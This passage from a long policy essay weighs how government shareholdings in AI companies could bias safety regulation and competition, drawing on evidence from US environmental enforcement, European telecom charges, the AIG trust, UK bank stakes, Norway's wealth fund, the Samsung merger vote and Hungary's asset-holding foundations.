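Suppose too that the rule prevents accidents and misuse that would cost the public $70 billion. An impartial regulator would adopt it, because the benefit exceeds the $50 billion cost to the owners. But a minister who worries about the public finances may count the government's loss twice, once as part of the owners' loss and again as a hole in the budget. If *L* is the fall in the company's value and *s* is the government's share of it, the minister will want benefits of at least

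(1 + *s*) × *L*.

With a 5% stake, that comes to $52.5 billion, and the minister accepts the rule. With a 50% stake, it comes to $75 billion, and the minister rejects the rule even though it would have left the country $20 billion better off.

Governments already face a version of this conflict because they tax company profits. The federal rate is 21%, so if the company paid the full rate, the same rule would cost the government about $13 billion in future tax even if it owned no shares. A 5% stake would add less than a fifth to that loss, while a 50% stake would nearly triple it. A fall in the share price is also much easier to see than a fall in forecast tax revenue. President Trump already talks publicly about the government's gain on Intel, and a president who does that will also have to explain any losses.

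Under Senator Sanders's bill, voters might feel the losses themselves. If a safety law cut the value of every company in the fund by 10%, the $350 billion a year that the senator expects Congress to have available would fall to $315 billion, a loss of about $100 per American. Voters might think the added safety was worth the money, but opponents would certainly use the loss to argue against the law.

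### What the company gets in return

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that public ownership would increase companies' influence over the government. A government that profits from AI companies, they write, has a reason to remove regulations, tolerate harm to workers and users, and promote AI where it doesn't belong. If the chipmaker Nvidia doubled in value from $5 trillion, the public's stake would double in value too, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but would rather tax data centres' energy use and have governments build their own AI models.

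They suspect that AI billionaires have been open to public stakes because they expect to gain more from friendlier policy than they give up. This would not be difficult with a small stake. Owners who give away 5% of a company break even if friendlier policy raises its value by about 5.3%. Getting rid of the testing rule would raise it by more than that, from $450 billion to $500 billion. The owners' remaining 95% would then be worth $475 billion, compared with $450 billion for the whole company under the rule.

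Giving away half of a company would be a bad deal for its owners, because its value would have to double for them to break even. Companies therefore have the strongest motive to seek favours when the stake they give up is small and voluntary, like the one OpenAI has offered. But the government's financial motive to grant favours is strongest when its stake is large, like the senator's.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as evidence. They say its wealth fund's oil shares have not made oil companies greener, and that the government's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The state holds its majority stake in the oil company Equinor separately from the wealth fund. It also taxes oil profits heavily, so it would depend on oil even if it sold every share.

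Their argument also assumes that the state shareholder wants high returns. The Senate bill requires its commission to pursue five public goals, even when that reduces profit. This should reduce the conflict of interest inside the commission but not in Congress, which would spend the money and could also pass or block AI safety laws.

### One owner at several rivals

A government that owned half of every leading AI company would have little reason to favour one over another, but it would also have less reason to want them to compete. If a price cut would bring one developer $3 billion in extra profit and cost its rival $5 billion, the first developer's other shareholders would want the cut. A government that owned half of both companies would lose $1 billion on balance, so it would do better if prices stayed high.

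Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law, forbids anyone to be a director of two competing companies. A government could obey it by sending a different person to each board. American Action Forum's *AI*, a commentary on Trump's and Sanders's ideas, objects that these directors would still represent one owner, which would have reason to manage the whole industry instead of helping one company beat the others. The Senate bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* questions how anyone could enforce the ban when all the public directors have the same legal goals. Federal competition officials would also have to investigate their own government's shareholdings.

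The think tank overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. By the think tank's own account, Section 8 covers shared directors and officers, and ordinary index funds own shares in most of America's large competing companies.

In AI, weaker competition might have a benefit. When a developer shortens its safety tests to release a model before a rival, much of its gain comes from taking the rival's customers, so a government that owned half of both companies would gain less from the race. But the same officials would then have a say over the pace and rules of every leading model, and a president who gained control of those officials would not have to gain control of each company separately.

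### Power plants, hospitals and water

The best American evidence on whether public owners get easier treatment comes from environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares publicly and privately owned facilities subject to the same rules. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusts for facility size, recent violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

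| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious, often persistent air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
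| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps in compliance are fairly small in absolute terms. In a given year, a public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be breaking the air pollution rules. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The difference in fines is the clearest sign of leniency, since chance could explain the other two gaps in enforcement.

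They offer several reasons for the pattern. A private company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility may need politicians to approve higher prices. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the same residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot easily shut the utility down. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of disputes and court cases over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then exempted the dam.

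Konisky and Teodoro include privatisation among the possible remedies. Stronger incentives and more help could also improve compliance, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

Only part of this applies to AI. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the law, so in most cases the enforcing agencies had no investment of their own to protect. The study is good evidence that one public body hesitates to punish another, but it doesn't test what happens when the regulator's own government would lose money.

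Fines should also work better on a company that is mostly private. If an AI company with a 5% public stake pays a $100 million fine, the Treasury receives $100 million and loses about $5 million on its shares. Even with a 50% stake, it gains $50 million overall. The government gains nothing from the fine only if it owns the whole company.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's exemption is more worrying for AI. A company whose profits paid for popular public benefits would have a good chance of getting a similar exemption from Congress. Officials would also find it hard to close a company whose models the army and the tax office used every day, but that would be true whoever owned it.

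### The price of a phone call in Europe

European phone companies are a closer match, because national governments owned shares in them, often less than half, and also set up their regulators. When the European Union opened phone markets to competition in the late 1990s, new companies had to pay the old national company for each minute of a call to one of its customers. Regulators had the final say over this charge. A high charge helped the old company's shareholders, including the government, and raised the new companies' costs.

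Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, collected 101 observations of these charges from 15 countries between 1997 and 2003. They also scored each regulator's independence from the government on a scale from 0 to 12. Regulators earned points for features such as fixed terms for their members, funding from the industry instead of the state budget, and powers not shared with a ministry. The average score was about 6.5.

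They preferred a model in which the extra charge that comes with state ownership, in eurocents per minute, is

*s* × (2.618 − 0.344 × *I*),

where *s* is the government's share of the company and *I* is the regulator's independence score. With an average regulator, full state ownership adds about 0.38 eurocents to a charge that averaged 1.07. A simpler method puts the figure at 0.46. One more point of independence removes most of the difference in the preferred model, and about two points do so in the simpler one. Where the government owned no shares, independence made no clear difference to the charge, which suggests that it worked by restraining governments that had money at stake.

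The study included governments with small stakes in their national companies, such as the Dutch (19.3% in 2003) and the Italian (3.5%). In the formula, the effect is proportional to the stake. With an average regulator, a 5% stake would add only about 0.02 eurocents, or 2% of the average charge, while a 50% stake would add about 18%. This suggests that OpenAI's offer would distort regulation far less than the Senate bill. However, the proportionality is an assumption of the model, and a small stake that began as a personal deal between a president and a chief executive might matter more than other stakes of its size.

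The study has other weaknesses. Many charges and regulators changed little from one year to the next, so the 101 observations from 15 countries contain less information than 101 independent observations would. When the analysis used only the first and last years, the results were similar in size but less certain. The score also measures formal rules, which can differ from practice. Britain got just 5.75, although most experts considered it Europe's model of independent regulation. Edwards and Waverman report that an earlier study by Bauer, covering the same countries in 2000, found higher charges under state ownership but no benefit from regulatory independence. They give it little weight because it had only 15 observations. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence that state ownership biases regulation than that an independent regulator can correct the bias.

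The result should apply best to decisions that help one AI company at another's expense, such as who gets an export licence or which new developers need government approval. A government with shares in OpenAI and none in a start-up would have much the same motive to favour its own company as governments that owned the old phone companies. The pressure may be greatest shortly before a sale, when a government wants the highest price for its shares. Sanders says his fund could not sell its shares, which would at least remove that pressure.

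Safety rules may be more vulnerable to this favoritism than phone charges. The new phone companies knew what they were paying and had reason to complain, but if a regulator quietly drops a safety test, the people at risk may not find out until something goes wrong.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

The usual remedy is to have one part of government hold the shares and another regulate the company. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which member governments revised in 2024, advises clearly separating the state's role as an owner from its other roles, especially regulation and policy-making. It also advises governments to enforce the law against their own companies as they would against competitors, and to keep the shareholder role separate from any agency that is one of a company's main customers.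 By that standard, the Pentagon should not vote shares in an AI company whose models it buys.

These guidelines are not binding and apply only to companies that a government controls, through a majority of the votes or an equivalent power. The Turkish fund's 26% stake in Turkcell would count because the fund names most of the board, but a passive 5% stake in OpenAI would not. The 50% stake proposed in the Senate bill might well count, because it comes with board seats.

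European telecom law is binding and more detailed. In its telecom code, the European Union (2024) requires any government that owns or controls a phone company to keep regulation structurally separate from ownership. It also protects regulators from ministers:

- The regulator's head, or each member of its board, has a term of at least three years, after an open selection on merit.
- The government can dismiss them early only if they no longer meet conditions that the law laid down before their appointment. It must announce the dismissal and give them its reasons, and a court can review the facts as well as the law.
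- The regulator may not take instructions from any other body about its work, and only an appeal body can suspend or overturn its decisions.
- It has its own published budget and decides how to spend it.

The United States has not separated ownership from regulation for the shares it already owns. The Commerce Department holds the government's stake in Intel and also administers export controls on advanced chips. Separation would mean moving one of those jobs to a department under a different secretary. The regulator's funding would also have to come from somewhere other than the public fund's dividends, because otherwise a rule that reduced AI companies' profits could reduce the regulator's own budget.

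Keeping the regulator's information from the state shareholder is harder. A regulator that tests unreleased models from every developer learns things that a shareholder could use to trade shares or to help one company against another. But a complete barrier between the two would also stop public directors from warning the regulator about dangers they learn of early. A law could let public directors report certain dangers to the regulator while forbidding the regulator to pass companies' secrets back. The OECD accepts that owners and regulators sometimes need to coordinate. If both had to publish a record of their meetings and the reasons for any exemption a state-backed company received, journalists and competitors could judge whether the coordination had become favouritism.

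### When both answer to the same leader

Putting ownership and regulation in separate departments doesn't help much if one person can dismiss the heads of both. Suppose one cabinet secretary votes the government's shares in an AI company and another runs the agency that tests its models, with separate staff, budgets and buildings. The agency proposes the six-month testing rule, and the president, who wants the share price to stay high until the election, tells the secretary in charge of the agency to drop it. The president can do this without anyone breaching the information barrier and without the state shareholder doing anything.

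The European evidence points the same way. During the years that Edwards and Waverman studied, European law already required governments to separate the control of their phone companies from the regulation of them. State-owned companies still got higher charges wherever the regulator's independence was only average. The law at that time insisted on independence from the phone companies but did not explicitly require full separation from politicians. The present code's limits on dismissals and instructions deal with that problem more directly. (They would be harder to copy in the United States, where the president has extensive control over federal regulators.)

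When the same president leads both the regulator and the state shareholder, there are also dangers unrelated to the share price. If directors chosen by the president had let a company's model help watch political opponents, a privacy regulator might be able to order it to stop, but probably wouldn't try if the president could fire them immediately. The president could also use regulators to pressure company boards. The testing agency could claim to find problems with a company's next model after its board refused a request, or delay a rival's model to reward a board that had agreed.

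A rule that government leaders can dismiss the regulator's head only for stated causes, such as misconduct, matters more than which department holds the shares. A government that plans to take a large stake should put this rule in place first, because once it owns the shares, its leaders will have a financial reason to prefer a regulator they can dismiss.

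## Can an arm's-length body hold shares without taking political orders?

An arm's-length body manages a government's shares under a mandate meant to keep ministers out of individual decisions. A government could protect the people who run it with fixed terms and limits on dismissal, as it can with a regulator. Governments that create such bodies almost always describe them as independent, so the description is weak evidence that they are. A better test is what a minister would have to do to get a particular vote, such as one to remove an awkward chief executive. The body is probably at arm's length if the minister would have to change a published rule or break the law, but not if a phone call would be enough.

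The table applies this test to the formal rules of four bodies. The Korean row describes the position in 2015.

| Body | Who appoints | Protection from dismissal | Who may give instructions | Are they public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIG Credit Facility Trust (US) | New York Fed, after consulting the Treasury | Dismissal only for stated causes, or by the other two trustees | Nobody, apart from four votes fixed in advance | Yes, in the trust deed |
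| UK Financial Investments | The Treasury, its only shareholder | Little, since an owner can replace directors | The Treasury, through a mandate | The mandate was; conversations were not |
| Norway's wealth fund | The cabinet appoints the central bank's outside board members | Four-year terms | The finance ministry, through general rules | Yes |
| National Pension Service (South Korea) | The president and the health minister | Little, since the same people can dismiss | Officially nobody, on a single vote | No |

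### AIG's three trustees

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional branch of the US central bank, agreed to lend the failing insurer AIG up to $85 billion. In return AIG had to issue shares convertible into about 77.9% of its common stock. The New York Fed did not want to vote these shares, because running an insurer could conflict with its work on monetary policy and bank supervision. In January 2009 it put the shares in a trust for the benefit of the US Treasury and chose three trustees, Jill Considine, Chester Feldberg and Douglas Foshee.

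On paper, the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) gave the trustees a great deal of freedom. Only they could vote the shares, including to elect and remove AIG's directors. They had to vote all the shares the same way, deciding by majority if they could not agree. They had no choice in four votes, all on technical changes to AIG's charter, such as raising the number of authorised shares from 5 billion to 19 billion. The New York Fed also stated its opinion that repaying the government and avoiding trouble in the financial markets were consistent with maximising the value of the shares, but called these views nonbinding.

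Another clause limited the government's ability to put its own officials on AIG's board, a danger the other three bodies largely ignored. The trustees could not elect anyone who held a senior job at the New York Fed or the Treasury, or had held one within the past year, and they could not join the board themselves. A Treasury secretary could therefore have put a loyal deputy on the board only if the trustees broke the agreement.

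The New York Fed could not dismiss a trustee just because it disliked how the trustee voted. It could remove one who faced charges for a serious crime of dishonesty, or whom it "reasonably determined" to be untrustworthy or neglecting the job. These limits gave the trustees real protection, but the New York Fed, which they might need to defy, would judge whether they had neglected their duties.

Other terms of the trust kept the trustees dependent on the New York Fed. They could not sell any shares without its approval. If somebody sued them, the New York Fed controlled their defence and normally chose their lawyers. The Federal Reserve's board in Washington could also revoke or amend the trust by changing the emergency authorisation behind it. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* nevertheless described the trustees as fully independent and free from political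 pressure.

Critics doubted the trustees' independence from the start. Feldberg (2009) told a congressional committee that he had begun his career at the New York Fed. The agreement barred the bank's current employees from serving as trustees but not its former ones, and its ban on financial ties exempted Federal Reserve pensions. The rule for AIG's directors was stricter than the rule for the trustees who elected them. The New York Fed said the Treasury had recommended Peter Langerman, who became a trustee in 2010.

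*Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, testimony published by the Mercatus Center, criticised the trustees' legal duties. The trustees were not liable if they acted in good faith, had no reason to think their conduct was unlawful, and reasonably believed it served, or at least did not oppose, "the best interests of the Treasury". They could also keep business opportunities for themselves without offering them to AIG or the government. The choice of the Treasury as beneficiary matters most for political independence, because a trustee's duty is useful when the beneficiary can complain about a breach, and the Treasury was the department most likely to ask for a political favour.

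There is no well-documented case of the trustees refusing such a request, so it is hard to say how they would have handled one. Considine, Feldberg and Foshee told Congress in May 2009 that everything they did was motivated by protecting the taxpayers' investment, and that the Fed and the Treasury were pursuing the same goal. The angriest political dispute at AIG was over pay, and the government won it without needing the trustees' help. In October 2009 a Treasury official with powers over bailed-out companies set the pay of AIG's top executives directly.

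The trust lasted two years. *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections*, a case study by Yale's New Bagehot Project, records that a restructuring in January 2011 moved the trust's shares directly to the Treasury, which sold them at a profit over the next two years. The trust served its purpose for a government that wanted to sell, but a government that wanted to keep the shares and use its votes would have tested the trust's independence much harder.

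### Britain's rescued banks

Britain set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI) in November 2008 to manage its shares in the banks it had just rescued. The government owned more than 80% of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and, at the peak, over 40% of Lloyds. UKFI was an ordinary company wholly owned by the Treasury. Its framework document and mandate required it to protect and create value for taxpayers, while taking financial stability and competition into account, and to leave the daily running of the banks to their managers. Its board included senior officials, but most members came from business. The UK Parliament's *UK Financial Investments Ltd 2013* (2013) describes the board as accountable to the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, and through the Chancellor to Parliament.

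A minister who wanted a particular vote would have had few formal obstacles. Shareholders in a British company can replace its directors by a simple majority, and the Treasury held all the votes in UKFI. The framework document left that power in place. UKFI later became part of UK Government Investments (UKGI), which manages the state's other companies. The later documents state their limits openly, and one that UKGI agreed after the merger preserves the Treasury's existing legal rights.

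HM Treasury's *UKGI Framework Document 2024* (2024) conveys no legal powers or responsibilities, though both sides agree to keep to it. A Chancellor could therefore ignore it without breaking the law.

Politicians could influence RBS without giving UKFI an order. When the bank needed more support in late 2009, the Treasury got a veto over that year's bonuses in return, and RBS's directors considered resigning over the veto. In January 2012 the board awarded the chief executive, Stephen Hester, shares worth almost £1 million. Ministers said it was the board's decision. But the press was furious, the opposition planned a House of Commons vote, and Hester gave up the award within days.

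The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, reviewed the arrangement in June 2013. It found that the government had interfered in the part-nationalised banks despite UKFI. Taxpayers had put £45 billion into RBS, so it was probably unrealistic to expect ministers to say that a bonus there was none of their business. The interference was also fairly mild, since nobody ordered RBS to lend to a minister's friends. Still, UKFI's independence depended on the Treasury's restraint, which was hardest to maintain when voters cared about the decision.

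### Norway changes the rules

Norway divides responsibility for its $2.1 trillion wealth fund more carefully. Parliament passes the law governing the fund, and the finance ministry must bring Parliament any decision that would materially change the fund's risk, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance model* explains. The ministry writes a public mandate, and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money. The bank must invest and vote independently of the ministry. Under this arrangement, it voted against Elon Musk's pay award at Tesla.

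The cabinet still chooses many of the people who run Norges Bank. By law, the bank's executive board consists of the governor, two deputies and six outside members. The cabinet appoints the outside members to four-year terms, for up to 12 years in total. A government could therefore change the board's outlook gradually, but could not easily dictate a particular vote.

Until 2025 the fund's ethical decisions went through another body, the Council on Ethics. The ministry wrote the criteria, the Council investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude, and Norges Bank made the final decision. Between 2015 and 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice, according to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. The bank did not always follow the advice, and put seven companies under observation when the Council had wanted them excluded. The recommendations and decisions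 were public.

Then the process threatened holdings that the government considered too important to lose. The fund had sold its shares in Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were used in the Palestinian territories, and Washington had publicly expressed concern. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reported that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the same rules would force the fund to sell its shares in three major AI companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, because of their work for the Israeli government.

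On November 4, 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025). The governing Labour Party opposed its usual allies and relied on conservative votes. Three days later the ministry issued temporary guidelines that stopped the Council from recommending exclusions and Norges Bank from deciding on them. The bank could still talk to companies, vote against their boards, or sell shares as an ordinary investment decision.

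Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the Council in protest. In Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), she disputed Stoltenberg's reason and said the decision "had no root in reality". If she is right, the government suspended a working system to protect Big Tech holdings that were not at risk.

Norway did fairly well by the test of the imaginary minister. Stoltenberg had to propose a general rule, explain it in public and find a majority, and he did not tell Norges Bank how to vote at Alphabet. Parliament had never promised to leave the ethical criteria alone, and it is hard to object in principle to elected representatives revising them. But the government turned the vote into new rules in just three days, and it did so because of a handful of named companies. The new procedure is also less open, because the Council now sends its assessments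 of risky companies to Norges Bank privately and outsiders cannot see which warnings the bank has ignored.

A government-appointed committee proposed a permanent system on October 15, 2026. The Council would remain independent and keep assessing companies, but Norges Bank alone would choose the response and would normally try to influence a company before selling its shares. The bank would keep publishing its exclusions and the reasons for them, according to the Norwegian School of Economics article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The proposal would also allow investment in some nuclear weapons makers from allied countries.

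The reaction to that proposal shows how hard it is to define a political order. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that a NATO member's fund could not invest in the companies behind NATO's nuclear deterrent. The right-wing Progress Party agreed with him, arguing that the fund should not be "an instrument of foreign policy". The Greens called the idea crazy. Labour needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026), so the fund's ethics may become part of a budget negotiation, though one the public will be able to follow.

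### The Samsung merger

The clearest case of a political order comes from South Korea. In 2015 the Samsung group wanted to merge two of its companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries. The merger would strengthen the control of the group's heir, Lee Jae-yong, who owned much more of Cheil than of Samsung C&T. Samsung C&T's investors would get 0.35 of a Cheil share for each of their own, which the American hedge fund Elliott said was far too little. Leading advisers on shareholder votes also recommended rejecting the deal.

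The state's National Pension Service was the largest single shareholder in Samsung C&T, with about 11%. A committee of outside experts handled the fund's difficult votes and had opposed another large merger weeks before. But the fund's own staff decided which votes counted as difficult. They didn't refer this one to the experts, and eight of the 12 members of an internal committee approved the merger.

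It needed two-thirds of the votes cast on July 17 and got 69.5%. About 84% of the shares took part, so the pension fund's 11% made up roughly 13.3% of the votes. If it had voted no, support would have fallen to about 56%. Even if it had stayed away, support would have been only

(69.5 − 13.3) / (100 − 13.3) ≈ 65%,

and the merger would still have failed.

The political pressure on the fund came to light because of a wider scandal that brought down President Park Geun-hye. Courts found that Moon Hyung-pyo, the health minister, had used his office to push the fund to vote for the merger, and that officials had worked to keep the decision away from the outside experts. The fund's staff had also inflated their estimate of the merger's benefits. In June 2017 Moon, who had since become the pension service's chairman, and Hong Wan-sun, the fund's chief investment officer, were each sentenced to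 two and a half years in prison, Moon for abuse of authority and Hong for breach of trust. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2022. Courts also convicted Lee of bribing Park, though in 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on separate charges of manipulating the merger.

Foreign investors sued South Korea under its trade agreement with the United States. Separate tribunals awarded about $54 million to Elliott in 2023 and $32 million to the investment firm Mason in 2024, plus interest and costs. South Korea argued that the pension fund had acted only as a shareholder. It lost a challenge to the Mason award in Singapore and decided to pay. The English Court of Appeal revived its challenge to the Elliott award in July 2025. Awards like these give a finance ministry a reason to discourage interference, but the money comes from taxpayers rather than from the minister who gave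 the order.

The most useful reform came in 2018, when any three of the outside experts gained the right to send a vote to their committee. The fund's staff could no longer avoid the experts by declaring a case easy. The fund also adopted a stewardship code, a public set of principles for how it would use its votes.

However, the health minister continued to chair the fund's top policy committee, and politicians remained interested in the fund's votes. In January 2019 Park's successor, Moon Jae-in (no relation to the health minister), said his government would use the stewardship code to hold the owners of large companies to account. Two months later the fund voted against keeping Cho Yang-ho, the chairman of Korean Air, on the company's board. He lost his seat because he got 64% support and needed two-thirds. The outside experts decided how the fund would vote, and the criminal charges Cho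 faced gave them good reason to oppose him, but their decision was also in line with the president's wish for the fund to be tougher on such owners.

### What stood up to pressure

The most effective protection in these cases was making politicians act in public. Stoltenberg could change the Norwegian rules only by publicly taking responsibility for the change, while Moon Hyung-pyo could influence South Korea's pension fund through private conversations and hope they stayed secret. Publishing the votes alone, as Sanders's bill requires, would not have helped in South Korea, because everyone already knew how the fund had voted but not who had asked it to vote that way.

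Outside experts could help only if the decision reached them. The Korean committee might well have stopped the merger, but its members never got to decide. The right of any three members to call in a case therefore matters more than a general statement that the committee is independent.

Whether an arm's-length body takes political orders probably depends more on who controls its leaders' jobs than on the wording of their mandates. Hong had a mandate to earn money for pensioners, but his position depended on the minister. The AIG trustees had better protection and a useful rule against putting serving officials on the board. Nobody is known to have seriously tested either safeguard.

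Governments could still use their other powers under all four arrangements. The US Treasury controlled pay at AIG through a law on bailouts, and the British Treasury got its bonus veto through a contract. An arm's-length body can refuse to vote the way a minister wants, but the minister can still threaten the company.

### When the asset is decisive AI

Most fund managers who have stayed free of politics hold small stakes in many companies. Norway's fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies and cannot hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them, so ministers seldom gain much by controlling its vote at a single company. Stanford Law School's interview with Bearer-Friend and Polcz describes a similar model for a public stake in AI. Bearer-Friend worries about giving the current administration more power and wants legal firewalls against direct presidential control. He points to CalPERS,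 California's pension fund for public workers, which manages over $300 billion and has a legal duty to its members.

CalPERS members watch their fund because their pensions depend on it, and they elect six of its 13 board members. A national AI fund would have more than 300 million beneficiaries, each with little reason to follow its votes. It might also own half of each of a few companies. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), a commentary for large investors, asks whether any public stake in AI should have to follow the Santiago Principles, voluntary standards for sovereign wealth funds. One of these calls for operational independence. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *GAPP Principle 6* rates Norway as having implemented it, but this did not prevent the hurried changes of November 2025. The temptation to interfere would be much greater with decisive AI, which could keep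 a leader in power for good, than it was with a few technology shares.

The threat of punishment would also lose some of its force. Suppose a leader values a secret order to the state shareholder at *G*, would suffer a loss of *F* if courts punished it, and expects a chance *q* of getting caught. The order is worth giving if *G* is greater than *q* × *F*. With a penalty of 100 and a 40% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 40, so a gain of 30 would not be worth the risk. Now suppose the AI gives the leader a chance *w* of staying in power beyond the reach of any court. The condition becomes

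*G* > (1 − *w*) × *q* × *F*.

If *w* is one half, the expected penalty falls to 20, so the same gain of 30 is worth the risk, and decisive AI would bring a larger gain. South Korea needed almost two years to convict anyone, and the merger went ahead. Prison sentences would do little to protect a country from a leader who used a similar delay to take control of the courts.

The financial mandates would be harder to copy too. All four bodies were supposed to protect the value of an investment, which made some kinds of interference easier to recognise. Advisers could compare the Samsung offer with the share price and see that it looked poor. A state shareholder that is meant to make AI safer must sometimes vote against profit, which makes a politically motivated vote much easier to disguise. A president who wanted to remove a stubborn chief executive could cite public safety. A mandate to maximise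 value would expose that excuse more often, but it would also prevent the shareholder from slowing down a profitable but dangerous model, and the power to do that is one of the main reasons for having a public stake.

Protections that work before a vote takes effect should therefore carry over best. A law could make any instruction to the state shareholder invalid unless the minister signed it and the shareholder published it some weeks before the vote. Britain already has a similar rule for spending. If a department's top official considers a minister's spending plan improper or wasteful, the official can insist on a written direction, which the government normally publishes. A few outside members could have the right to call in any vote on an AI company's directors, as in South Korea, and the AIG rule could keep recent officials off the company's board. A government could avoid publishing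 an instruction about a military model by classifying it, so the law would need to give at least some people outside the executive the right to read it.

These rules would make it risky to give an honest shareholder a secret order. They would do much less against a leader whose appointees already knew what was wanted and so needed no orders.

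## Can independent trustees become a way to keep power after losing an election?

An independent trustee, like those who held the US government's AIG shares, has a legal duty to vote shares on other people's behalf and does not take orders from the government. Trustees with removal protection, who can be dismissed only for stated causes, can safely refuse a minister. They can also refuse the next government's ministers, which is a problem if the first government filled the board with its friends.

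A defeated leader normally passes the state's shareholder votes to the winner, but trustees protected from removal keep the shares they hold. A party could therefore use a trust for entrenchment, arranging institutions so that it keeps control after losing an election. Hungary has come closest to testing this. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government moved universities, land and large blocks of shares into foundations whose trustees were almost impossible to remove. His party, Fidesz, lost power in April 2026.

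### How the trustees became almost irremovable

The law calls these bodies public-interest asset management foundations. The government built their protection in stages:

1. In December 2020 Fidesz and its allies used their two-thirds majority to amend the constitution. From then on, only a "cardinal" law could regulate how such foundations were created, run and closed. Parliament can change a cardinal law only with two-thirds of the votes of the members present.
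2. In April 2021 parliament passed that law, Act IX of 2021.
3. The state gave the foundations buildings, land, money and shares, which then belonged to them.
4. A founder can normally appoint a foundation's trustees and rewrite its charter. The state handed these rights to the boards themselves.
5. The trustees had no fixed terms and could stay for life. Only the existing trustees could choose new ones.

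*Ez az a törvény, ami miatt magzatpózban sírhatnak a fideszesek* (Rovó, Tóth-Szenesi and colleagues, 2026), an article on the law that later closed many of the foundations, reports that the boards could lose their rights only by giving them up voluntarily. The arrangement looked safe from any new government without a two-thirds majority. In the 199-seat parliament, a party could win 100 seats and form a government but still be 33 votes short of replacing one trustee.

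Most of these features are harmless in other settings. Many charities and private universities have boards that choose their own successors, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began in 2023 with the same rule, though with one-year terms. In Hungary, however, one political camp controlled the first appointments, and the other rules then preserved its choices.

Corvinus University in Budapest was the first to move to the foundation model, in 2019, and within a few years foundations ran 21 universities, most of the country's state university sector. The Corvinus foundation received 10% of the oil company MOL and 10% of the drugmaker Richter. In 2020 the government gave another 10% of each company to Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college and network of research institutes close to Fidesz. A foundation that MOL set up jointly with the state held roughly another 10% of MOL. Rovó and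 colleagues cite a State Audit Office count that at least 3,000 billion forints (more than €8 billion) of public property went to the foundations.

The shares mattered mainly for their dividends, but they also carried votes. If the three foundations that held MOL shares had voted together, their combined 30% stake could have defeated an ordinary proposal backed by about 70% of the other votes.

### Autonomy from whom?

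The Orbán government said the foundations would give universities autonomy. A university with its own property and a stable board would depend less on the yearly budget and the party in office, and could set salaries and work with companies more freely. The old system had also limited universities' independence, because chancellors chosen by the government had controlled state universities' finances since 2014.

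But the government's own people took many of the seats, and a trustee who also serves in the cabinet can't be independent of it. The justice minister, Judit Varga, chaired the board behind the University of Miskolc. Népszava's *Tizennégy kekvát törölt a Fővárosi Törvényszék, vége az MCC-nek* (2026) lists the heads of several other foundations. Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director (and no relation), chaired MCC's. János Lázár, the construction and transport minister, chaired a foundation that held a historic stud farm. János Áder, a former president of Hungary, led a climate foundation. There were exceptions, such as the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Ferenc Krausz, who chaired a foundation for advanced research.

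The trustees did not give the universities much autonomy either. When the government transferred Budapest's University of Theatre and Film Arts to a foundation in September 2020, it ignored the university's nominees for the board. The new board took over powers from the university's senate, the university's leadership resigned, and students occupied the building for more than two months. The government that replaced Orbán's has promised to return such powers from the boards to the universities, according to Portfolio's *Döntött a kormány* (2026).

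The new government also says the foundations behaved like private bodies while managing state property, and often did political work (Mandiner's *Megkezdődött a közérdekű vagyonkezelő alapítványok átalakítása, itt a menetrend* (2026)). This claim comes from a political opponent, but the list of chairmen makes it plausible. Although the foundations were well protected from future governments, they were never very independent of the government that created them.

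### The European Union withholds money

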